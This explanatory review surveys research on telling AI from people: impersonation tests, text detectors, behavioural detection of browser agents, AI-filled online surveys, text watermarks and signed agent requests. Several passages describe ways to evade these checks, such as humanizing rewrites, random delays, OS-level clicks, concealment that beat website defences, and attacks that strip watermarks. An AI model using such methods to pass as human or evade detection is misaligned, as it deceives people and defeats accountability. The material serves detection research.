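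An AI that passes for a young stranger may not pass for a judge's old friend. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with the Personal Imitation Game, in which an interrogator chats with a friend and with someone pretending to be that friend, and has to say which is real. When all three were humans who knew each other well, interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, about what guessing would give.

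Wellyanto and colleagues then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to build an AI that impersonated their lead author. They gave it his personality test results, a description of his writing habits, a 2,400-word autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages from ten years of chats. Before each reply, the system retrieved the 50 passages from the archive that best matched the conversation. The interrogators were his friends, and nobody told them that an AI was playing.

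In ten rounds, the AI and another of the author's friends both pretended to be the author, and interrogators picked the AI seven times. In twenty rounds, the AI was up against the author himself, and interrogators picked the author thirteen times. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. Thirteen out of twenty is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 82%. When asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI.

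The rules made the impersonator's job easier. Players had to discuss a set problem, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and couldn't ask each other what they had given for a birthday. The AI tended to overdo the author's style, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting in the same format three times. It also ignored an insult that he would have answered. One interrogator recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but didn't respond to it. Wellyanto and colleagues mention another study in which current methods failed against acquaintances but did far better against strangers.

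### Software on the same conversations

Software can find differences between AI and people in conversations that fooled the participants. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment and had programs pick out the human witness in each pair. The original interrogators had identified the human in 54.6% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector, did so in 89.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.9% and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%. The programs couldn't ask questions of their own.

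The persona fooled the chatbots for the same reason that it fooled people, or at least to a similar extent:

| Judge | AI without persona | AI with persona |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68.5% right | 39.9% right |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. It seems to measure features that slang and a shy manner don't alter. But it was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which both chatbots identified every time. GPTZero has learned to recognise language models, and ELIZA is not a language model. Hager and colleagues also caution that the best judges are newer than the models they judged, and may have seen output from those models in training.

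Zhang and colleagues, from the neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman's group at Harvard, tested more kinds of behaviour. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models in six tasks: captioning images, naming their main colour, listing the objects in them, looking around them, associating one word with another, and conversing. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The judge usually saw one answer or conversation and had to say whether it came from a person or an AI.

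In the conversation task, human judges recognised 66% of human contributions and 47% of AI ones, an advantage of 0.13. The AI judge was a support vector machine, a simple program that learns from labelled examples to separate two groups. It was given only single sentences, yet it recognised 65% of the human ones and 67% of the AI ones, an advantage of 0.32. On captions, people had an advantage of 0.13 and the program 0.55, although it was not given the pictures. On word associations, the software recognised 91% of the machine answers and people recognised 47%, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*.

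Much of this lead came from training. When Zhang and colleagues gave the program only as many labelled examples as people had received in a short practice session, people did better on captions, the program did better on word associations, and they were about equal on conversation. When the program had to judge conversations by a model it had never seen, it did slightly worse than people. Most of the AI models in the study were old, such as GPT-3 and Blenderbot, an early Meta chatbot. In the conversation task, Blenderbot was the hardest model for people to detect and the easiest for the program.

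### Detectors on finished text

The best current evaluation of text detectors is *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the texts written entirely by a model. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only a prompt and the text, also caught 97%. Among 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Pangram flagged none as AI and Gemini flagged one.

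With no errors in 9,687 texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but other researchers have found similarly low rates. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts, which included Reddit posts, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of 1%.

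General-purpose models have only recently become good at this. On a smaller sample, with the same prompt, GPT-4o from 2024 judged 55% of texts correctly and Claude Fable 5.2 judged 94%. (These figures give equal weight to pure and mixed texts, and the mixed ones are harder.)

Software's main weakness is text that a person drafted and a model rewrote. The best general model in Desai and colleagues' comparison recognised 81% of it, and a specialised detector called ProseLens recognised 48%. Part of the problem is how AI prose is defined, since one of the collections counts a text as AI prose once a model has changed 2% of its words. But Pangram also missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of the scientific abstracts that a model had rewritten, depending on the field, even when its label for partial AI use counted as a catch. The share it missed varied greatly with the version of the model that rewrote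 the abstracts.

Treating every "mixed" label as AI catches more of these texts but also wrongly flags more people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labelled the essays "AI", but GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence labels were also counted.

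The detectors also agree less on texts that nobody selected for a benchmark. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an older version of Pangram on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed about 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. Without a record of how reporters wrote the articles, nobody can say which detector was right.

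Text length also matters. The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection average about 750 words, while a social media post may be a sentence or two. For one short post, Zhang and colleagues' advantage of 0.32 on single sentences is a better guide than the 97% figure, although it comes from a simple program and older models.

### Non-native writers

Early detectors were much worse, especially at judging text by people writing in a second language. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

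Many of those detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI text tends to have low perplexity because language models choose words to which they assign a high probability. A person with a limited vocabulary also writes predictably. When Liang and colleagues used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average share flagged as AI-written fell to 11.6%.

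Jiang and colleagues found the opposite in 2024 with essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. The detectors they trained on these essays separated human writing from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and didn't disadvantage non-native writers. The two results are compatible because a detector trained on many exam essays by non-native speakers can learn that simple English is normal in them, while Liang tested detectors that others had built.

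The 61.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to the best detectors of 2026. Many scientists write in English as a second language, and Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 abstracts. Even if just 500 of the abstracts were by non-native writers, including the one flagged, the false-positive rate for that group would be 0.2%. But published abstracts are more polished than learners' exam essays, and, as Garland argued, a low average can hide a high rate for a few people who happen to write like an AI. Desai and colleagues also excluded texts in other languages from their false-positive rate because they suspected that some were machine translations.

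### Why software succeeds where people fail

Much of the evidence a detector uses comes from a model's default style. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text written by a huge number of people. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant, which makes its writing much narrower in style unless users ask for something else. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), for example, the AI agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's.

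The style is so consistent that software can often tell which company made the model. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 texts by 34 models, one at a time and without a list of candidates. It identified the right company for 99.8% of texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The strongest judges described the three styles similarly: GPT hedges and uses many aphorisms, Claude is charitable to opposing views and ends quietly, and Gemini piles up adjectives and invents quotations. They attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. This fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's output.

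Default style can't be the whole explanation, because GPTZero still detected models that were playing a persona. Favourite words don't explain the rest, because a classifier that Hager and colleagues trained only on word frequencies in the same conversations did no better than guessing. A small neural network that processed the words in order reached 78%.

Detectors also learn from far more examples than people do. A commercial detector is trained on a large collection of labelled texts, while an interrogator in Jones and Bergen's experiment judged four games. Zhang and colleagues' human judges didn't improve significantly after a short practice session with feedback. Recognition depends on this exposure. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts from models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. It also named the human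 author of 92% of stories by writers it said it knew well, but of none by writers it didn't know.

Finally, most AI text isn't written to pass as human. In a typical benchmark, researchers give a model a topic and a length, and it writes as it normally would. Many students and reviewers who use AI probably prompt it the same way. But in the Turing tests, researchers tell the model to fool the judge.

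### How close the results come to the ceiling

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest advantage any judge can have, so each measured advantage is a lower bound on TV. In tests with two players, the advantage is the absolute difference between the share of right answers and the share of wrong ones.

| Test | What the AI was doing | Judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 playing a persona | People | 0.46, if reversed |
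| Segersven and Henttonen | Following its own prompt to seem human | People | 0.03 |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Imitating one man | His friends | 0.30 |
| Hager and colleagues | Trying to seem human, with or without a persona | GPTZero, one conversation at a time | 0.55 |
| Desai and colleagues | Writing normally | Pangram 4.1 | 0.97 |

Ignoring sampling error, the distance for ordinary AI prose is therefore at least about 0.97, which leaves little room for a better detector. Sadasivan and colleagues had expected the distance to shrink as models improved. It hasn't shrunk for text that people get by simply asking for it, even though models in 2026 are far more capable than they were in 2023.

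In conversation, human scores are a poor estimate of how well the best possible judge could do. The Finnish and personal results are too small to rule out an advantage of zero. The interrogators' answers on Hager and colleagues' pairs amount to an advantage of 0.09, but GPTZero had an advantage of 0.55 on single conversations, so the real distance between the AI and human conversations was much larger than the interrogators' answers suggest.

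However, those models were used to fool people, not to evade GPTZero. Operators who want to evade software can use tools that "humanize" AI text by rewriting it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram's high scores for AI text largely disappeared after such rewriting. That removes most of one detector's advantage, which may be all that matters to a school that relies on it, but a detector trained on the rewriting tool's output might still recognise the text.

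## Does the way AI agents use a browser give them away?

The way an AI agent uses a browser usually gives it away, unless someone has tried to disguise it. In three controlled studies from 2026, programs that analysed pointer movements, clicks and keystrokes distinguished AI agents from people with almost no errors. But the programs mostly recognised the software that operates the browser for the AI model, and an operator can replace that software.

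### What a website can record

A website receives information about a visitor before the page appears. To set up an encrypted connection, the browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. Each request for a page or picture then includes headers, short lines of text that give details such as the browser's name and the user's language. Once the page has loaded, a script on it can log what the visitor does.

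Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test website with a script that records the pointer's position up to 60 times a second, the moment each key goes down and comes up, and every click and scroll. The script normally sends the log only when the visitor leaves the page, so that its own messages don't get mixed up with the visitor's requests.

A script can also read details of the computer through the browser, including its screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Together, these details form a browser fingerprint. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes each visit with 418 measurements of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour.

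### Clicks without a moving mouse

Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors to classify visits as human or bot, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated a Chrome browser. A simple neural network labelled 39.1% of these sessions as human, a transformer called SAINT 34.5%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 30.0%. The fourth detector, XGBoost, also uses decision trees but labelled none of them as human. Choudhary and colleagues consider this a coincidence, because XGBoost relied on clues it had learned from bots, such as missing scroll events, that agents happened to share.

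They then added a third label, "agent", and trained new detectors on examples of all three classes. These detectors identified every agent in the test data and never labelled a person or a bot as an agent. The result held for three types of detector, each trained ten times on different samples.

Choudhary and colleagues blame the two-label design for the earlier failures. But the new detectors were also trained on examples of agents, unlike the old ones. The researchers concede that a two-label detector would class agents as bots if its training data included agents labelled as bots. Website operators who only want to know whether a person is present therefore need examples of agents more than they need a third label. The third label is useful to operators who want to treat agents and simple scripts differently.

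The detectors succeeded because of Playwright, the program that carried out Claude's actions in the browser. When a person moves the mouse to click something, the browser reports a stream of pointer positions along the way. The person then holds the mouse button down for about a tenth of a second, a little longer or shorter each time. Playwright's clicks came without that stream and lasted less than two milliseconds. Playwright also scrolled pages without the events that a mouse wheel produces.

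The number of pointer events per second and the variation in click length were enough to catch every agent without mislabelling anyone else as one. A detector that used only the straightness of the pointer's path labelled every session as an agent's, so it caught every agent but had an advantage of 0.

Choudhary and colleagues also tried to disguise the agent. They gave it curved pointer paths, then paths from a neural network trained on human data, and finally recordings of people's pointer movements, adjusted to fit the page. The detectors still caught all 1,274 disguised sessions, because a human path doesn't change how Playwright delivers the click. The team had first hypothesised that agents would pause to think and then act in a burst, but the detectors still caught every agent when the team dropped all four measurements of that rhythm.

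These results come from a narrow setting. All the agent sessions used one model family and one automation program, on ten tasks, and the bots were simulated. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, so they include pointer movements but no typing or scrolling. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the test using only the measurements that apply to both kinds of session, and the detectors still caught every agent. But the people and the agent never used the same pages, so the detectors may also have learned differences between the two sets of recordings. Each run tested about 154 agent sessions, so the true detection rate could be as low as 97.6% even if a run had no misses.

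### People and agents on the same pages

Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and reply to a forum thread on the same test website, so that differences between pages would not affect the comparison. Five of the agents were commercial: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source.

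A classifier then predicted whether each visit came from a person or an agent, and which agent it was. Its F1 score was 0.82 using the browser fingerprint and 0.999 using behaviour. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a class's visits that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

The fingerprint did worse because an agent that runs on its owner's computer usually shows that computer's properties. On the same Mac, Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had identical fingerprints. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students had used their own computers. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents could well share fingerprints in practice.

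Behaviour was much more distinctive. None of the seven agents moved the pointer continuously. It jumped straight to whatever they clicked. They also entered text in unusual ways:

| Visitor | How text gets into a field |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V, even when it reports that it is on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V |
| Claude for Chrome | Fills the field without keystrokes, unless the user tells it to type |
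| Manus | Types with about 1.4 milliseconds between keys |
| Skyvern | Inserts most of a long text at once and types the last 20 characters |
| Person | Types slowly and unevenly, often pressing the next key before releasing the last |

A classifier that learned from two of the tasks did much worse on the third. From behaviour alone, its F1 was 0.63 to 0.80, depending on which task it had not seen. Mistaking one agent for another also lowers F1, so the score doesn't show how many people the classifier would flag as agents. Adding the browser fingerprint raised F1 to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the agents had used the same few computers for all three tasks, so the classifier may partly have recognised the computers.

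Detecting agents by their behaviour also takes time. The behavioural score kept improving for about three minutes, but most agents finished their tasks within three minutes. A website that relies on behaviour alone may therefore not get its best answer until the agent is about to leave. With the fingerprint included, the score levelled off after about a minute.

Kang and colleagues compared six agents, each making 30 visits, with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers. Their classifier told the agents and people apart with 100% accuracy using behaviour, 86% using the timing of requests, 82% using the headers and 77% using the encrypted connection. Some headers contradicted one another. For example, most requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent, named Microsoft's Edge browser in one header and a windowless version of Chrome in another.

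The 100% figure may overstate how well behaviour separates agents from people. Four of the agents skipped the last page on every visit, while the people had instructions to complete every page. The classifier's behavioural data included which pages each visitor had opened, so this difference alone could have separated those four agents from people. The classifier also made no errors on 30 people, but with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could still be about 10%.

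The network results have a different flaw. To protect their privacy, participants used a laptop belonging to the research team, so a classifier that seems to recognise human network traffic may be recognising the laptop instead. The order of encryption methods, one of the clearest differences between agents, probably also reflects the computer, because Chrome changes the order depending on whether the processor has special support for one of them.

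### How well do commercial systems do?

Commercial detectors, which face agents they have not trained on, have done less well. Wang and colleagues turned on the bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan and sent all seven agents to their website. Six completed every task, and Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products.

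This also affects web traffic statistics. Fortune (2026) points out that bot-detection systems can measure only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature. An agent that does neither is counted as a human visitor.

Several comparisons come from Roundtable, which sells its own detector. Its *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* reports that Google's reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect Operator, an early OpenAI agent. Its *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five systems: reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, FingerprintJS Pro, Cloudflare Turnstile and Roundtable's product. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%.

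Roundtable has a commercial interest in these results as a competitor, and it chose which agents to test. A detection rate also means little without a false-positive rate.

Website owners usually can't check either rate, because they don't know who their visitors are. In *Why we use CAPTCHAs*, Ullrich (2026) reviewed a few months of Turnstile results from some of his site's pages. Only 1 of about 300 requests had passed, and he concluded that 99.7% came from bots. That figure counts every failed request as a bot, though Ullrich noticed a false positive on the login page. It also doesn't separate AI agents from simple scripts, which are easier to stop.

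### AI respondents in online surveys

Researchers who run surveys online depend on such signals, because they will treat any AI answer they miss as a person's. Many recruit through platforms such as Prolific, which pay participants for each study, so a participant can get paid for almost no work by having an agent fill in the survey.

Even a small share of AI answers can distort a survey. Suppose 40% of people would answer "yes" to a question, but 50 of the 1,000 respondents are agents that always answer "yes". The result would be 43%, and that three-point error could be larger than the effect the researchers are looking for.

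Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, describe what happened in one of their own studies on Prolific. In a pilot, they logged copying and pasting on a page with an open-ended question, and 45% of participants did one or both. Some of the answers obviously came from a chatbot, such as abstract summaries of all the earlier instructions. For the main study, the team added several checks:

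| Check | Share of participants flagged |
|---|---|
| Tick-box CAPTCHA at two points in the survey | 0.2% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 behaviour score below 0.7 | 2.7% |
| Hidden white text that asks for an irrelevant word | 1.6% |
| Attempts to copy or paste | 4.7% |

The behaviour score and the hidden text mostly flagged different people. Sixteen participants included the hidden text's keyword, "hazelnut", in their answers, but only two of them had low behaviour scores. Perhaps the other 14 operated the browser themselves and had a chatbot write their answers, though some could also have used an agent that scored well.

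A few participants passed the hidden-text check, had perfect behaviour scores and never tried to copy or paste, yet gave identical nonsensical answers. Nobody knows how many AI answers the checks missed, or how many flagged participants had done nothing wrong. Someone who copies a question, for example, may only want to translate it.

Passing a check once is also weak evidence that a human is in control for the rest of the session. Rilla and colleagues note that many agents can hand control to their owner when they meet a CAPTCHA, then carry on once the owner has solved it. Stricter checks may also affect honest participants. If people suspect that their partner in an experiment is an AI, they may cooperate or reveal less, which changes the behaviour the researchers wanted to study.

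### Signs of the tool and signs of the mind

Nearly all the evidence in these studies comes from the tool through which a model acts. The model itself produces only decisions, such as "click the search button". The tool turns each decision into browser events, and different tools can produce very different events from the same decision.

Claude, for example, behaved differently in two studies. In Wang and colleagues' study, Claude for Chrome made the pointer jump to its target and filled in text fields without pressing keys. In Kang and colleagues' study, Claude worked from screenshots through a tool that simulates a mouse and keyboard, and it moved the pointer from one click to the next and typed text one character at a time. The studies may have used different versions of the model, but the difference in tools is the more likely explanation.

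Different AI models use a browser in recognisably different ways. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same research and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, using the same automation software. A classifier given only the models' actions and their timing identified one model with an F1 score of 0.96. The average across all models and tasks was about 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The most useful features were the delay before a model's first action and how much its later pauses varied.

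When Lugoloobi and colleagues switched to different automation software, the classifier did little better than chance. After training on sessions from both programs, it reached an F1 of 0.74 to 0.81. A website can therefore recognise a model's habits only if it has examples of that model working through that tool. The study compared the models only with one another, so it doesn't show that any of these habits would distinguish a model from a person. Even the timing may depend partly on the computers that run the model, which the study varied only in part.

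Random delays between actions made the models much harder to identify until Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained the classifier on delayed sessions. The retrained classifier relied more on what the models did, such as where they clicked and how often they followed links. These choices are closer to signs of how a model thinks, and an operator can't remove them just by changing the timing.

Signs of the tool are easier to remove, because an operator can switch tools and keep the same model. Choudhary and colleagues expect their detector would probably miss agents that send their clicks through the operating system, as some already do. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) stress-tested coordinated concealment in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, and their agent got past website defences 89% of the time.

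A program could in principle send a browser the same events that a hand on a mouse would, and no theorem guarantees that these signals will always distinguish agents from people. The total variation distance between people's sessions and Playwright's may be close to 1, but that result applies only to Playwright, not to every program that could control a browser. Publishing a detector even helps imitators, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge, because it identifies what they have to match.

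Signs of how a visitor thinks might last longer than signs of how they move the pointer. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* links to an essay by three of the company's researchers, who argue that people and language models work under fundamentally different constraints and that scaling up AI will widen the gap. But a wider gap in ability helps a website detect agents only if they don't hide it. To hide it completely, an agent would have to hesitate, lose interest and change its mind as people do over a whole visit. That is probably harder than faking a pointer path, but no theorem rules it out either.

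## Can AI output and AI agents be marked so that they are recognisable?

The company that runs an AI can mark its output so that anyone with the right key can recognise it, even if nobody could tell the unmarked output from human writing. An agent's operator can likewise sign the requests the agent sends to websites. Both methods depend on the operator's cooperation, so neither exposes an AI whose operator wants it to pass for a person.

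Marks don't contradict the limits on detection. Suppose a person and an AI both end half of their emails with "Best wishes" and half with "Kind regards", at random, and their emails don't differ in any other way. The total variation distance (TV) between their emails is 0, so no judge can do better than guessing. Now the AI's operator gives a website a secret list of coin flips, one for each email, and has the AI write "Best wishes" for heads and "Kind regards" for tails. To anyone without the list, the AI's emails look the same as before. But the AI's endings match the list every time, while a person's match half the time. The chance that a person matches it ten times in a row is about one in a thousand, so for the website, the TV after ten emails is 0.999.

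The formula for the best possible accuracy still holds, but now applies to the emails and the list together. Schnell describes watermarks and signed records as two ways to change the experiment. A watermark changes what the AI writes, and a signed record gives the judge something to examine besides the text.

### A secret preference for certain words

A text watermark doesn't need a separate list for every email. In a common design, the program that runs the model uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. After "the weather was", "lovely" might be green and "pleasant" red, while after "the hotel was" it could be the other way round. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, note that the basic idea is a classic in steganography, the study of hidden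 messages.

Suppose the marked model picks a green word 65% of the time. A person doesn't know the colours and picks green about half the time. If $G$ of a text's $n$ words are green, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2},$$

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what a person would average. In 200 words, a person averages 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the marked model averages 130. A count of 130 gives a $z$ of 4.24, which fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach. A common cutoff in statistics, 1.645, would flag about 5% of human texts.

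The false-positive rate hardly depends on how a person writes, because the key sorts the words at random. A detector that looks for predictable prose may wrongly flag people who write in a second language, but a watermark check has no such bias. (Repeated phrases can distort the score, so the checker should count each one only once.)

A school would have to check essays against the key of every company whose model a student might have used. With 20 keys and a 5% false-positive rate for each, about 64% of honest essays would match at least one key. With a cutoff of 4.24, fewer than one in 2,500 would.

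This kind of watermark changes which words the model chooses, so the model sometimes writes "lovely" where "pleasant" would have been better. Someone who asks it for the same sentence thousands of times can notice the bias.

### Marks that outsiders cannot detect

Christ, Gunn and Zamir showed how to mark text without any change that outsiders could notice. They ask three things of a watermark:

- Undetectability: the marked model is computationally indistinguishable from the original to anyone without the key, even someone who chooses the prompts.
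- Soundness: text written independently of the key almost never counts as marked.
- Completeness: someone with the key almost always recognises marked text, provided the model had enough freedom in what to write.

An undetectable watermark leaves the text as good as before, since a noticeable drop in quality would be a way to tell the watermarked model from the original.

Their method resembles the list of coin flips. It turns each token into a string of bits, about 17 of them for GPT-4's vocabulary. Suppose the original model would write a 1 as the next bit with probability $p$. The marked model takes a secret number $u$, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and writes a 1 if $u$ is at most $p$. This happens with probability $p$, so each bit is as likely to be a 1 as it was in the original model.

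The checker knows $u$ but not $p$, which depends on a prompt that the checker hasn't seen. It gives each bit the score

$$s=\begin{cases}\ln(1/u) & \text{if the bit is 1,}\\ \ln\big(1/(1-u)\big) & \text{if the bit is 0.}\end{cases}$$

In human text, $u$ has nothing to do with the bit, and the average score is 1. The marked model writes a 1 only when $u$ is small enough, which raises its average. Over 400 bits, or about 24 tokens, human text averages 400 with a standard deviation of 20. The average for marked text depends on how much choice the model had:

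| Probability of the likelier bit | Average score of marked text |
|---|---|
| 50% | 677 |
| 90% | 530 |
| 99% | 422 |
| 100% | 400 |

No undetectable watermark can mark text that the model was certain to write. If a model always answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, a watermark that changed the answer would be noticeable. Short or formulaic messages therefore often can't carry a mark, and many of the posts a website would like to check are short or formulaic.

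A model that used the same secret numbers for every response would give the same answer whenever someone repeated a prompt. To prevent this, the marked model writes the opening of each response with ordinary randomness. It then generates the secret numbers for the rest by feeding the opening and the key into a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The response doesn't show where the opening ends, so the checker tries every possible point.

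Christ and colleagues proved that this gives any language model a watermark with all three properties, if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers routinely assume they exist. The total randomness a text needs for reliable detection grows with the square root of its length, so a text four times as long needs only twice as much. A second version of the method recognises an excerpt if the excerpt itself contains enough randomness.

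The watermark doesn't help anyone without the key. They can tell the marked model from people only as well as they could tell the original model from people, using any signs it already showed, such as its style.

A company could publish its watermark key so that anyone could check a text for the mark. This would not make the text worse for ordinary uses, but anyone with the key could also write text that scores highly on the check and appears to come from the company's model. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), Fairoze and colleagues avoid this by embedding a digital signature in the text, which anyone can check without holding a secret. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025), Wang and Shang propose a practical watermark, which they tested on two small models, and a separate theoretical one with a proof of undetectability.

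### Can someone remove the mark?

A watermark that outsiders can't see may still disappear when someone rewrites the text. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the text much worse. A weak watermark only has to survive certain changes, or copying and pasting. (This is a different Zhang from the one who compared human and AI judges.)

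Strong watermarks have been proved impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a new text answers the prompt as well as the original did. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a series of such changes can lead to a wide range of other good answers within a practical time. For any watermark, an efficient attacker can then obtain an unmarked answer that is at least as good, with high probability. The attacker needs neither the key nor a model as capable as the marked one.

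The new answer may differ in meaning from the old one. This doesn't matter to a student, who can hand in any essay that would get the same grade. But the theorem doesn't cover someone who needs to keep the exact content, such as the particular claims in a news report.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on three text watermarks. For one, the average $z$ fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just below the common cutoff. GPT-4 preferred the originals only slightly, though this comparison covered only texts from which the team had removed the mark. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI improves, because a model that can write a good answer should usually be able to recognise one.

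In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) replied that the assumptions did not hold in practice. They marked 270 texts from a Llama model with three kinds of watermark and edited them with several automated methods, in some cases up to 1,000 times. AI judges correctly identified which of two originals an edited text came from in all 4,555 tests, although under the second assumption the edits should have removed all trace of the original. The best automated judge of quality agreed only moderately with people, with an F1 score of 77%. On average, the edits removed the mark from 26% of texts, and from only about 10% once people had excluded those whose quality had dropped.

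These results don't refute the theorem, because it applies only when its assumptions hold. Some texts lost their mark while remaining traceable to their originals, so an attack can succeed even when the second assumption fails. The 26% is an average over several methods, so an attacker who picked the best one could do better. The automated judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may understate what newer models can do.

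A writer may not have to remove a watermark at all, because anyone with access to an unmarked model of similar quality can ask it for a new text. Openly released models make this easy. Most text watermarks are added by the program that picks words from the model's probabilities, not by the model itself. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model with a program that leaves out the mark. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), by Christ, Gunn and others, addresses this problem, but even a perfect solution would not affect the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

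### How an agent signs its requests

An agent that browses or buys may write very little text, but it sends a request for every page it visits. A website has traditionally relied on a header in which the visitor names its own software, and anyone can fake that header. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes a protocol that replaces the visitor's word with a digital signature. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is developing it. The September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, sets out these steps:

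1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, at a web address it controls.
2. Before the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to sign a short text. This includes the website's name, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature starts and stops being valid.
3. The agent sends its request with three extra headers. They contain the signature, a description of what it covers, and the address of the public key.
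4. The website fetches the public key from that address, unless it has a recent copy, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the website applies whatever rules it has for that operator's address. It may admit the agent, limit its requests or block it.

Someone who copies a signature can't use it on another website, because it covers the website's name. It may still work for other pages on the same website until it expires, unless the agent made it cover the page as well. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

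### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a certain address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised what it is doing. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again with a new address.

The signature also doesn't show what kind of visitor sent the request. Xu and colleagues point out that a person, a simple script and an AI agent are indistinguishable if they hold the same credential. Suppose a company rents out browsers that run on its servers and signs every request they send. One customer may control a browser with an AI model, another with a ten-line script, and a third by hand, but their requests will all carry equally valid signatures.

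Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, therefore propose a separate test of whether a language model is taking part. Whoever takes it has to answer questions about long reports, which the website generates from private templates. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using 1,647 tokens on average. A website that needs evidence of both who signed and whether a model took part has to check the signature as well as run this test.

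Rented browsers also hide the person behind a request. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category of "signed agents" for services that act for their end users rather than for one company. The signature identifies the service, and Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how websites cannot see the user behind such an intermediary. If one customer spams a forum, the forum can block the service's address, but that also blocks every other customer.

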